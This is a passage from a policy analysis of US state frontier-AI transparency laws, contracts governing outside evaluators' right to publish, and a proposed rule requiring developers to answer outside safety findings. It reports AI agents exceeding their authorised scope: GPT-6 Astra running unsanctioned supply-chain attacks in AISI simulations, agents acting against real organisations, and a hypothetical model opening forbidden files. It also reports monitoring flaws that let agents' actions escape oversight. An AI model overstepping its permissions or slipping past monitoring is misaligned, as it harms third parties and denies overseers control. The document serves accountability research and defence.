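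In New York, the outcome would be almost the same. In Illinois, Tarn would have to make its summaries machine-readable, and from 2028 an auditor could examine whether Tarn had followed the framework. Under the EU Code, the AI Office would see the result of 14 out of 40, how the experts graded the plans, and some of the plans themselves, but the public might still see only a general description.

SB 53 also doesn't specify what Tarn must do about the result. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that a company could identify a substantial catastrophic risk from a model already in use and have no obligation under SB 53 to reduce it. This is slightly too strong, because a large developer must describe how it applies safeguards and must follow its own framework. If Tarn had promised extra protections above a certain score, it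 would have to provide them, but Tarn wrote its framework without specifying a score.

Legislators could fix most of this by requiring developers to publish a list of every test under the framework, with its result, and by treating any missing result as a redaction. Tarn could still withhold the plans themselves. A developer might respond by moving awkward tests outside its framework, so the rule would work better if it covered any test the developer used in deciding whether to release the model.

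### What California still has to decide

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes SB 53 as a law meant to produce evidence for future policy. Because companies know most about their models, the law relies on them to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check their claims. Much now depends on how officials apply the law, and the report identifies several choices California must make early, including which companies to cover, how detailed their safety frameworks should be, and how to sort information about incidents.

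How detailed the frameworks are may matter most for publication. Developers have to summarise only the tests they run under their framework, so a vague framework leads to a vague report. If Tarn's framework had listed its five tests and the score that would be worrying on each, readers could have noticed that the system card didn't mention the planning exercise. But tests go out of date quickly, and a developer with a very detailed framework may keep using an old test because it must justify every material change within 30 days and replacing the test is a nuisance.

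California has few ways to settle what counts as an adequate report. Its Office of Emergency Services can adopt rules that recognise equivalent federal standards for incident reporting, but SB 53 gives the office no general power to define an adequate framework or summary. The state could publish guidance, or the attorney general could challenge a weak report and let a court decide. New York's new office can write rules, so New York may end up setting the standard.

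The Carnegie report's writers are well informed but not entirely detached. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar helped lead the expert group whose advice shaped SB 53, and he has since joined Anthropic. Another writer now works for California's Office of Emergency Services. The report describes the law as a first step and calls for California to strengthen its ability to evaluate models. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, also considers mandatory transparency the right starting point, because the technology changes too fast for more prescriptive rules.

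### The case against separate state laws

Frontier developers release the same models across the country, so critics think one national rule would make more sense than a different rule in each state. New York, for example, gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, while California gives them 15 days. Pozza, Scott and White, lawyers at the firm Wiley, argue that New York has created "another unique state standard" that conflicts with the Trump administration's efforts on AI policy. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that discouraged states from regulating AI.

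Each new law can also add a requirement that earlier laws lacked. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the audit requirement in Illinois has no equivalent in the California or New York laws it compares. If ten more states each added one requirement, safety staff might spend more time on paperwork and less on testing. Developers will also have to send sensitive summaries about internal models to agencies in three states, which creates a security risk because a thief would need to break into only one agency.

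These concerns are reasonable, but so far they apply more to incident reports, audits and registration than to publication. The three states require summaries of the same four things, by the same deadline, from the same companies, and a developer can meet all three states' requirements with one system card as long as the summaries are machine-readable. The concerns would be stronger if New York used its power to add publication requirements, or if another state defined a frontier model differently. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, notes that US states already disagree on key definitions and on scope.

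Supporters of the state laws mostly want national rules as well. The Daily Herald reports that Governor JB Pritzker, before signing the Illinois bill, said Congress and the president should pass similar legislation but had been unwilling to. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* quotes Newsom calling for "robust, national regulations". In Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026), Wiener said SB 53 would make a good national standard and called it absurd for the federal government to do nothing while telling the states not to act either.

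The disagreement is therefore largely about what a federal law would contain and whether states could go further. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, so a weak federal standard could leave the public with less information than it has now.

Illinois could lose its public reports even without such an override. Its law lets developers comply by meeting a federal standard that the state has recognised as equivalent. That standard must include similar incident reporting and independent audits and aim to address catastrophic risk in a substantially equivalent way, but public test reports aren't listed among the conditions. Developers could argue that a federal system of confidential audits qualifies, and the state agency would have to decide whether a standard without public reports was equivalent.

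## Protecting outside evaluators' right to publish

Under the state laws, developers summarize their own tests. A report by an outside evaluator is one of the few ways to check those summaries, but SB 53 gives evaluators no right to publish one. A private contract between the evaluator and the developer usually determines whether the report is published and what it leaves out.

### How a developer can shape a report

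A developer usually chooses who conducts an outside evaluation and when, so it can influence the report without changing the text. In their paper on embedded assessments, Charnock and colleagues warn that developers who arrange reviews case by case may be more willing to do so when they expect a good result.

The developer also decides what the evaluator can see, and an evaluator that is free to publish still cannot report on what it never saw. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), outside evaluators until recently often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo argues that such tests could not have caught the problems behind the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it wants to be an embedded evaluator.

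Evaluators also need enough time. METR and Redwood Research originally planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident. They got six because OpenAI agreed to extra visits, which let them clear up questions and address weaknesses in earlier versions of their report. OpenAI could have refused, and the evaluators would have had to publish a weaker report or none.

A developer that reviews the draft can argue about what belongs in it. Charnock and colleagues give the example of a near miss that revealed an important weakness. A developer might press the evaluator to leave it out of a short summary because it did no harm.

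Finally, the developer decides whether to work with the evaluator again. Even without a threat, an evaluator that depends on a few companies for access or income knows it could lose them by publishing a harsh report. NPR describes a "lopsided power dynamic" between developers and evaluators, who have no uniform set of rules to rely on.

### Who pays for outside testing

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* maps every evaluation cited in 75 system cards to the organisation that ran it and that organisation's funders. Of the 519 evaluations, 68% were internal. The same few outside evaluators appeared in several developers' system cards, and some had received money from developers whose models they helped evaluate. Most of the funding came from a small group of philanthropic, corporate and government sources, and it was more concentrated than chance would explain.

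Because funding is concentrated, an evaluator that loses one funder may struggle to find another, though this doesn't prove that anyone softened a finding. The mapping covers only the evaluations that developers cited, so it could miss outside findings they preferred not to mention.

According to METR's *Featured Research*, the organisation takes no payment from developers for its risk assessments, though Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and tokens (free use of their models). Refusing payment removes one source of pressure, but a developer can still threaten to withdraw access.

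Anthropic's arrangement with the consulting company Accenture is more troubling. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work as an embedded evaluator, and that the two companies already run a joint business group. Accenture is large enough to survive losing the evaluation contract, but a damaging report could also hurt a product it helps sell.

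More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations objected to such ties in an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They wanted evaluators to have no other significant business with the developers they assess, to accept no payment that depends on the findings, and to have funding that would continue after an unflattering report. Many of the signatories work for evaluators and would benefit from these terms, but auditors in other industries follow similar rules. Developers could provide funding of this kind by paying into a common fund and letting somebody else choose the evaluators.

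### Four kinds of publishing terms

Developers' safety frameworks offer evaluators little protection. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored 12 frameworks against 65 criteria drawn largely from risk management in other industries. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. The paper found that phrases such as "as appropriate" make it hard to tell whether a company has kept a commitment. Promises about outside testing often have this problem. Anthropic's policy provides for external evaluations "as appropriate", and OpenAI's "when available and feasible". Neither phrase commits the company to letting an evaluator publish.

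The contract therefore matters more than the framework. It can divide control over publication in four main ways:

- The developer must approve the report, so the evaluator can publish only what the developer accepts.
- The evaluator expects to publish, but an exit clause lets the developer stop it.
- The developer can remove certain kinds of information from the report but can't block the rest.
- The evaluator publishes as of right, and the developer can only comment.

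Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. If the contract defines nearly everything inside the company as confidential, the evaluator effectively needs the developer's approval to publish the report.

Charnock and colleagues discuss an exit clause under which the evaluator would still disclose the purpose and dates of any review that the developer stopped. Suppose evaluators conduct ten reviews and find serious problems in three. If developers stop two of those three, the public sees eight reports, and the share with serious problems appears to be 12.5% instead of 30%. The disclosures would at least reveal that two reports were missing, and readers could infer, like Grossman's apple buyers, that the missing information was unfavorable.

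An exit clause might persuade a nervous developer to try its first outside review. But it also lets the developer keep the worst findings from readers. Charnock and colleagues recommend guarantees that developers can't block publication.

The terms of recent reviews vary widely, even when the same evaluator does the work. Charnock and colleagues describe the first two reviews in the table below. Information on the others comes from Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

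| Review | What the evaluators could publish | What the developer could remove | What they could reveal about the removals |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's Frontier Risk Report on four developers, May 2026 | A full report, without the developers' approval | Some supporting context came out | No specific notice of each omission |
| METR and Redwood on the Hugging Face incident, August 2026 | A detailed report | Any non-public information beyond an agreed description of the scope and terms | How significant the redactions were |
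| METR and Redwood on OpenAI's monitoring, October 2026 | A broad summary | Sensitive information | Nothing independently |
| METR's embedded access at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Its own assessments, which Anthropic can't block | Narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture | The nature of each removal, and whether METR considers it justified |
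| METR on AI-driven research at Anthropic, November 2026 | Its conclusions and whatever evidence Anthropic left in | Any non-public information | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether findings depended significantly on it |

The Frontier Risk Report shows that an evaluator can get nonpublic information from developers and keep control of its report. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI answered METR's detailed questions about their models' capabilities, how they used AI internally and how they monitored it, and their answers included information that was not in their public documents.

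The report also drew on METR's three weeks inside Anthropic. METR had found that changing a single setting could make Anthropic's system mislabel an AI agent's traffic, so that the agent's actions bypassed monitoring. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. The report allowed other developers to look for similar flaws in their own systems. Its main weakness was that it didn't mark omissions, so readers couldn't tell which passages had lost important context.

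The monitoring review at OpenAI had weaker terms. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher, who got deep access to OpenAI's code and documentation. They found several vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but only the summary was made public. OpenAI told the evaluators it had since patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. They said they expected future evaluations to be more transparent.

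### When the evidence stays inside

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) examines how to ensure that outsiders' new access produces useful results. METR's November assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research shows the difficulty. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

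Anthropic said that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This reason is serious and not only commercial, since helping every developer move faster could itself increase the risk. But METR also reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. Other experts might have read it differently, but they can't assess evidence they haven't seen. Readers are left with the kind of verdict Cotra complained about, although from a better-informed source.

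METR had at least negotiated the right to disclose whether its findings depended significantly on redacted information, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Charnock and colleagues want every evaluator to state whether redactions are material to its conclusions.

Suppose an evaluator concludes that a developer's monitoring is weak. If the developer redacts the name of the monitoring software, the evaluator can say that the conclusion doesn't depend on it. If the developer redacts the share of harmful actions that the monitoring caught, the evaluator can warn readers that the main evidence for the conclusion is missing. Without these statements, readers might think the two reports are equally well supported.

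A statement describing a report's redactions can't replace the evidence, and it is sometimes hard to write. METR found that it couldn't clearly describe some of the redactions without revealing the information Anthropic wanted to protect. But the statement is usually a small burden on the developer, and it discourages redactions that would make a report appear to lack substance.

### What developers pledged in September 2026

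In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting outside evaluators with ongoing access, desks in its offices and permissions like those of its own risk staff. He said they should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control", according to Reuters. Charnock and colleagues report that he would let Anthropic redact security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or third-party confidential information, but not a finding simply because it was unfavourable. The exception for commercially sensitive information is the weak point, because it could cover a great deal at a company whose main asset is knowing how to build AI.

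OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised evaluators employee-like access. Days later, OpenAI said that assessors should have "editorial independence" but that developers should be able to protect sensitive information.

The White House Accord, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed at the end of September, covers more companies but appears to promise less. According to NPR, the companies pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices. That wording doesn't specify who decides what the public sees. A company could hire an evaluator, keep the whole report private and still claim to have honoured the pledge. The Accord is voluntary, as are both companies' pledges.

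Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that on 5 October, weeks after the pledges, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. One person said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October. Anthropic disputed that it had sought such control in all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it already knew controlled their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said that it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

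A week later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR had begun receiving employee-like access and would publish its results. UA.News reports that METR is the only evaluator in the top tier of a three-tier system. Evaluators in the middle tier get less access but can also publish without approval. In the bottom tier, evaluators such as SecureBio do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

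The bottom tier falls short of what Amodei said, although he was talking about embedded evaluators, and SecureBio's narrow reviews may not count as embedded evaluation. Biology also fits awkwardly in this tier, because results about weapons are the most dangerous to publish in full and among the most important for the public to know. Anthropic could review such reports for hazardous details without being able to block their publication.

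METR's November report is harder to reconcile with the pledge. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from it, which covers much more than the categories UA.News had listed three weeks earlier. METR and Anthropic may have agreed on the assessment separately, before the new terms applied. If not, the narrow categories gave evaluators less protection than they seemed to.

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including Apollo Research, Goodfire and METR. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the Accord. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, found this plausible and praised the choice of assessors, but argued that the agreements didn't provide the employee-level access Altman had promised. He hoped this first phase would lead to that stronger arrangement.

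So far, Anthropic has gone further than OpenAI in protecting the right to publish, at least for one trusted evaluator. But outsiders mostly know about these terms from press reports and the evaluators. Developers could remove much of the doubt by publishing the clauses on access, funding and redaction in every evaluation contract. Readers would then know whether a favourable report came from an evaluator that needed permission to publish it.

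Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) adds that publication terms alone won't make the pledges worthwhile, because embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators have too few resources or their findings carry little weight in development decisions.

### A clause that meets developers' concerns

Developers have good reason to want to see a draft. Evaluators make mistakes, especially when they have had only a few days to understand a complicated system. In the Hugging Face investigation, METR and Redwood had to ask OpenAI how it had put together some of the data, and delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. Someone who knew the system might spot an error before it embarrassed both sides.

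A draft may also describe a vulnerability that attackers could still use, or contain customers' data. Embedded evaluators can pick up trade secrets by accident, for instance by overhearing a conversation about another project. Reuters reports that the companies feared evaluators' staff would take such knowledge to rivals, and that one measure under discussion was to bar evaluators from being embedded at one company while working at another. This could protect secrets, but it would make each evaluator more dependent on a single developer and prevent it from comparing companies first-hand. Charnock and colleagues suggest cooling-off periods before an evaluator's staff can join a competitor, which would do less damage.

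Outside evaluation also carries a legal risk for developers. After a data breach at Capital One, a federal court ordered the bank to hand over a report by a security consultant. A developer that invites evaluators in may likewise create evidence for its opponents in court, a risk it can avoid by refusing them. Charnock and colleagues suggest requiring evaluators to tell the developer about any legal demand for their records, where the law allows, and to seek confidential treatment. But they think developers must accept most of the risk of embarrassment, since the purpose of the review is to find problems.

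None of these concerns requires a veto. A contract could deal with them in terms like these:

1. The evaluator controls its methods, findings and conclusions. It may always publish the dates and scope of the review, the access it had and who paid.
2. The developer gets the draft 15 business days before publication and may point out factual errors. The evaluator decides whether to change the text and includes the developer's comments on any point they still dispute.
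3. The developer may redact only customers' or personal data, legally privileged material, trade secrets, details of unfixed vulnerabilities, and information that would help someone cause serious harm. It may not redact a finding because it is unfavourable.
4. The evaluator marks each redaction, gives the reason and states whether its conclusions depend on the missing information.
5. A redaction that protects an unfixed vulnerability ends when the developer fixes it. After 90 days, the developer must justify any extension.
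6. If the developer misses the deadline, the evaluator may publish.
7. The developer may not sue the evaluator, withhold payment or cut off access because of findings made and published under these terms.

The fifth term matters because some fixes are quick. Anthropic took less than a day to fix one of the bugs METR found in its monitoring.

These terms would have allowed METR and Redwood to publish far more than a summary of their work on OpenAI's monitoring. They would have helped less with METR's November report, because Anthropic could have called much of the missing evidence a trade secret. If a conclusion depends on withheld evidence, the contract could also require the developer to offer a substitute, such as a range instead of an exact number, and to let a second outside expert see the original.

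No clause can force a developer to renew a contract with an evaluator it dislikes, since the developer can always give another reason for declining. Multi-year agreements and funding from other sources would help.

### Testing without an invitation

Researchers who test a public product on their own initiative don't need the developer's approval to publish, but they may be punished for the testing. Developers' terms of use commonly forbid attempts to get around safeguards, which is what a safeguards test involves. The developer can suspend the researchers' accounts, as happened during GAO's investigation, and it might sue them. Researchers may also worry about breaking anti-hacking laws.

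A legal safe harbour is a developer's promise not to take legal action over good-faith research that follows stated rules. The idea is established in software security. Charnock and colleagues note that CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, advises organisations to treat such research as authorised and to commit not to pursue legal action against the researcher. In 2024 Longpre and colleagues proposed the same protection for people who test AI models, along with a technical safe harbour that would protect their accounts from suspension.

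At an October 2024 workshop held by researchers from Stanford, MIT, Princeton and the non-profit Humane Intelligence, many speakers supported both protections. Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (2024) reports that one speaker, Nicholas Carlini of Google DeepMind, described attacks that extracted personal information from a model's training data or stole parts of a working language model. Developers would want to know about both weaknesses, but his research could look like theft from the outside.

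The main objection to safe harbours is that an attacker could claim to be a researcher. The protection therefore needs conditions. Researchers might have to use only their own accounts, stop if they reach other people's data, keep no dangerous material and report serious flaws privately before publishing. For the technical safe harbour, someone must also decide who gets a protected account. A university or another independent body would be a better choice than the developer, which could reject its critics.

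Rules on when researchers can publish are also harder to write for AI than for other software. Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence told the workshop that AI systems are probabilistic and that it is difficult to identify exactly what harm they cause and how. A software bug usually has a definite fix, after which the researcher can publish, but a chatbot that gives dangerous advice in one conversation out of 50 may never have a definite fix. A rule that makes researchers wait for one could therefore delay publication indefinitely. A safe harbour should set a maximum wait, perhaps 90 days, with more time only for details that would help an attacker.

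A developer's promise also binds only that developer, not prosecutors or another company whose systems an AI agent reaches during a test. Only legislation could give researchers protection that covers every developer and that no company can withdraw after a finding it dislikes.

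## Requiring developers to answer outside findings

SB 53 doesn't require a developer to say what it did about a finding that someone else published, so an evaluator with full rights to publish can still get no reply.

### What the Belfer Center counted

The best evidence on how often developers reply is the Belfer Center study, which Stephen Casper, Kunal Singh, Max Kamachee and Jonas Raedler published on 18 November 2026. They collected 449 reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, dating from March 2023 to August 2026, and identified 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models in them.

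Most of the findings did not call for a reply. The team classed 211 as adverse findings that rested on evidence, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and might amount to a credible safety hazard under developers' own published safety frameworks. These frameworks are a sensible standard because a developer can't easily dismiss a risk it has promised to manage. Of the 211, 179 also met the team's preset criteria for significant risk. The team found no specific and proportionate public response to 154 of those 179 (86%).

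A response counted only if the company publicly credited the finding for a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. Just 25 findings received such a response.

The result is easy to misread because, under this definition, unannounced and uncredited fixes count as no response. Developers can have innocent reasons for not crediting an evaluator. For example, one change may address several findings, or the company's own testers may have found the same flaw first. A public rebuttal also seems to count as no response because it isn't a mitigation, even if the developer was right. Developers also had only a few months to answer the findings from summer 2026.

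So the 86% may include flaws that developers quietly fixed. If they fixed half of the 154, 77 flaws would remain, or 43% of the 179. Nobody outside the companies knows whether they fixed more or less than half.

Governments did little to make up for this. The study documented policy uptake for 40 of the 211 findings, and only one case involved binding action. It compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and concluded that formal mechanisms like theirs could make companies respond more consistently.

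### How OpenAI answered AISI on Astra

AISI published *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) on 28 September 2026, too late to be included in the Belfer Center's count. It reported that Astra had attacked software projects outside its assignment without being asked to. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs and the older GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%. GPT-5.5, which AISI tested on a smaller set of scenarios, never did.

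*Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of 100 scenarios written by an AI model, each run five times. In each scenario, Astra faced a hard hacking exercise in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Another AI model simulated everything Astra interacted with, so no real system was at risk. AISI also switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, the filters meant to block this kind of activity, to see what Astra would try without them.

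The 29.2% is therefore not a rate for ordinary use. AISI designed the scenarios to provoke the behaviour, and the filters would probably have stopped much of it. Clearer instructions also reduced the number of completed attacks. In the ten scenarios most likely to provoke an attack, Astra completed one in 26 of 50 runs, but in only 4 of 49 when AISI added a sentence saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. However, some runs ended before the model had time to finish, so the true rate in these scenarios could be higher.

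AISI's biggest worry about its own result was that Astra often suspected it was in a simulation, and may have behaved worse because it thought nothing was real. Souly and colleagues still found the behaviour concerning, because Astra sometimes attacked targets it had described as probably real, and some of the mistakes it claimed to see in the simulation did not exist.

OpenAI had known about the problem for weeks. Its system card, published with Astra on 3 September, included the doubts about simulation and results from an earlier version of AISI's test. Astra misbehaved in 60 of 499 runs of that version, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly. OpenAI deserves credit for disclosing this on release day.

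OpenAI's shorter public summary, *Safety overview* (2026), published the same day, was less candid. It left out AISI's result and said that Astra was better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. OpenAI did have evidence for this. Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that in one of OpenAI's own tests, Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did. Across more than 54,000 simulated coding tasks, Astra also received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

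OpenAI's tests and AISI's support opposite conclusions. Both could be right, since a model may respect limits in everyday work and ignore them when stuck on a very hard problem. OpenAI was well placed to explain the difference but did not try to in its launch summary.

OpenAI took some steps that were relevant to the finding. When it released Astra, it extended its monitoring for misaligned behaviour to all outside use of the model with tools, which required significant computing power. It also scrapped the release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying this version "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within scope and authorisation. But Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* attributes that decision to internal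 testing. According to LBC's *OpenAI 'not racing to the bottom' on AI safety, MPs told*, an OpenAI vice-president later cited the decision to a parliamentary committee as evidence that the company takes safety seriously.

In these statements, OpenAI does not identify any change it made because of AISI's finding, so they would not count as a response under the Belfer Center's definition. That seems a little harsh, since OpenAI published the result, added monitoring and held back a model with similar faults. But readers still can't tell whether OpenAI attributes AISI's result to the simulation, to a flaw it thinks monitoring adequately contains, or to a flaw it is still trying to train away.

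OpenAI has shown that it can answer an outside finding quickly. In July, AISI ran one hacking exercise 122 times with live internet access, and in 10 of those runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI catalogued 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It told OpenAI on 3 August, and the next day OpenAI (2026) published an account of what Sol had done and under what conditions, and promised to review its approach to outside testing "in the coming weeks".

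This reply was much better, but it was also easier to write. The remedies concerned how evaluators set up and supervise their tests and did not address why the model had gone beyond its task. The promise also had no firm date, and there was no public list where anyone could check whether OpenAI had kept it.

### Accident investigators, drug inspectors and bug hunters

Federal law in the United States already requires a formal answer to some outside safety findings. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates plane crashes and other transport accidents in the country. It can recommend changes but can't order them. When it sends a recommendation to the Secretary of Transportation, the secretary must reply in writing within 90 days and say whether the department will adopt all of it, adopt part of it or refuse. The reply must include a timetable for whatever the department will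 adopt and detailed reasons for whatever it refuses.

The public can read both the recommendation and the reply. The NTSB then judges whether the reply is acceptable, and can close a recommendation while noting that the action taken was unacceptable. However, the law requires a government department to answer but not the airlines and manufacturers that also receive recommendations, and this gap matters for AI.

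When FDA inspectors find problems at a drug factory, they usually give the company a written list of observations, called a Form 483, at the end of the visit. The company has no legal duty to answer it, but the FDA generally considers any reply that arrives within 15 business days before deciding whether to send a warning letter, which it would publish. A company that wants to avoid the letter therefore has a strong reason to reply on time with a credible plan to fix the problems. A warning letter normally sets another deadline of 15 business days, and the FDA may inspect the factory again before closing the case.

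Software companies answer outside findings mostly because outsiders set a deadline. Under coordinated disclosure, a researcher who finds a security flaw tells the maker privately and agrees on or announces a date for going public, so the maker can't keep the flaw secret by ignoring the researcher. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for such flaws, gives makers 90 days. If the maker fixes the flaw in time, the team normally waits another 30 days to publish the technical details, so that users can install the fix. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University normally publishes after 45 days, whether or not a fix exists.

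In 2025 Project Zero also began trying out an earlier notice. About a week after reporting a flaw, it announces the product's name, the date of the report and the deadline, but no technical details.

AI regulators could borrow something from each system:

- the NTSB's public record, with the recommendation and the reply side by side, and the right to refuse if the reasons are public too;
- the drug inspectors' short deadline, and their practice of going back to check;
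- Project Zero's early notice, which tells the public that a problem exists without telling attackers how to use it.

Other features would not transfer well. Ninety days is too long for a first reply when OpenAI released Astra in September and planned a new version for October. An NTSB recommendation comes from one government body after a careful investigation, whereas AI findings come from hundreds of reports of very uneven quality, which somebody would need to screen. Drug companies take inspectors seriously partly because the FDA can refuse to approve products made at a bad factory. No US agency has a comparable power over AI models, so developers would need a legal duty to reply.

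### A response rule

A workable rule could start from the Belfer Center's criteria. A finding would qualify if it identified the developer and the exact model version, described the test conditions and the number of runs, and concerned a serious risk covered by the developer's safety framework or by law. Without the reference to law, a developer could avoid answering by deleting a risk from its framework. The evaluator would not need the developer's invitation, so findings about products already on sale would count.

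A public body, such as the new office in New York, would check within five business days that the report was complete, but would not judge whether the finding was true. If it rejected a report, it would publish the reason.

The developer would then have 15 business days from receiving the report to give one of three answers:

| Answer | What the developer must publish | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
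| Fixed, or to be fixed | The change, the versions it covers, who is responsible and the date | A retest |
| Disputed | Its evidence, including any test that gave a different result | A separate process for contested results |
| Risk accepted | Its reasons, the other safeguards it relies on and what would change its mind | A review when the next model comes out |

The developer would have up to 90 days from the report to fix the problem. If people were already being harmed, it would have to reply within days and take temporary measures. It would have to answer any finding it received before release in the system card.

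Charnock and colleagues' proposal for embedded assessments suggests much of what the first answer would contain. A developer could publish which recommendations it will adopt, who will carry them out and by when, and then report its progress periodically. The rule would make these optional steps compulsory and extend them to findings from outside the company.

An honest refusal to act on a finding is more useful than a vague promise, though some people will object to letting a developer accept a risk. A developer can also have good reasons to refuse. Jain told journalists that OpenAI has to balance staying within scope against "laziness", in which a model gives up at the first obstacle. A developer might reasonably decide that a stricter model would be much less useful and only slightly safer. It would have to say so publicly, and customers could disagree.

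Under this rule, OpenAI would have had to answer AISI's first Astra result on 3 September. It could have disputed the finding because of the doubts about simulation, accepted the risk because of its filters and monitoring, or promised further training. It had already published most of the material for any of these answers, so it would only have had to choose one and connect it to the finding.

All the answers would go into a public log. Each entry would give the model, the type of risk, the date of the report, the deadline, the answer and the result of any retest. The log could leave out technical details until the developer had fixed the flaw. Researchers repeating the Belfer Center's study could then tell whether a developer had fixed a flaw without announcing it, disputed the finding or not responded, which they can't do now.

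The developer should not be able to mark its own entry as fixed. Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute described evaluation to NPR as a cycle of testing, fixing and testing again before a release. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) includes this cycle in its plan for independent bodies that would assess AI companies under public oversight. The company would document what it had done and why, and the assessor would then retest in proportion to the problem and check whether the fix had broken anything related.

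The original evaluator can usually run a retest most cheaply because it already has the test. But it may want its finding to look important, so for serious findings the developer should be able to request a second evaluator chosen by the public body.

Like the original test report, a retest should cover both the model alone and the product with its safeguards on, and the log should record both results. If OpenAI had responded to AISI by improving the filters, a repeat of AISI's test would have shown no change, while a test of the product might have shown a large one.

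### A finding from report to retest

Suppose Tarn Labs, an invented developer, promises in its framework to test for loss of control. A university group tests the company's model, Tarn 3, as an office assistant and finds that in 48 of 400 tasks (12%), the model opens files the user told it to leave alone. The group gives Tarn Labs 200 of the tasks so that the company can reproduce the problem, and keeps the other 200 secret. Each set includes 24 of the failed tasks.

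| Date in 2027 | What happens | Status in the log |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | The group sends its report to Tarn and the public body | No entry yet |
| 8 March | The public body confirms that the report is complete | Tarn 3, acting beyond permission: answer due 22 March |
| 22 March | Tarn promises a fix, names the manager responsible and warns its customers | Fix due 30 April |
| 30 April | Tarn releases version 3.1, which it has trained to respect file restrictions | Awaiting retest |
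| 14 May | The group finds 1 failure in the 200 shared tasks and 14 in the 200 secret ones | Partly fixed |
| 28 May | Tarn adds a separate program that blocks access to restricted files | Awaiting retest |
| 11 June | The group finds 2 failures in the secret tasks, and Tarn accepts the remaining risk with reasons | Closed, with a review at the next model |

Without a retest, the matter would have ended on 30 April, when Tarn said it had fixed the problem. Tarn might have believed this, since the new version did almost perfectly on every task the company had seen. On the secret tasks, however, failures fell only from 24 to 14, a drop that could easily be chance. This showed that the training had mostly taught the model to pass the tasks Tarn had seen.

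The second fix worked much better. With two failures in 200 runs, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate was about 3.1%, by the same method as for the pathogen requests. But if customers gave the assistant 10,000 such tasks a day, even a true rate of 1% would mean about 100 failures daily. Tarn would have to explain why that was acceptable. It might say that the remaining failures involved only old shared folders and that its software alerted the user each time. A hospital could decide that the explanation wasn't good enough for patient records.

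If Tarn had missed the deadline of 22 March, the entry would have read "no answer". That is a modest sanction for a large company, but it would at least give customers, journalists and the regulator a specific question to ask.

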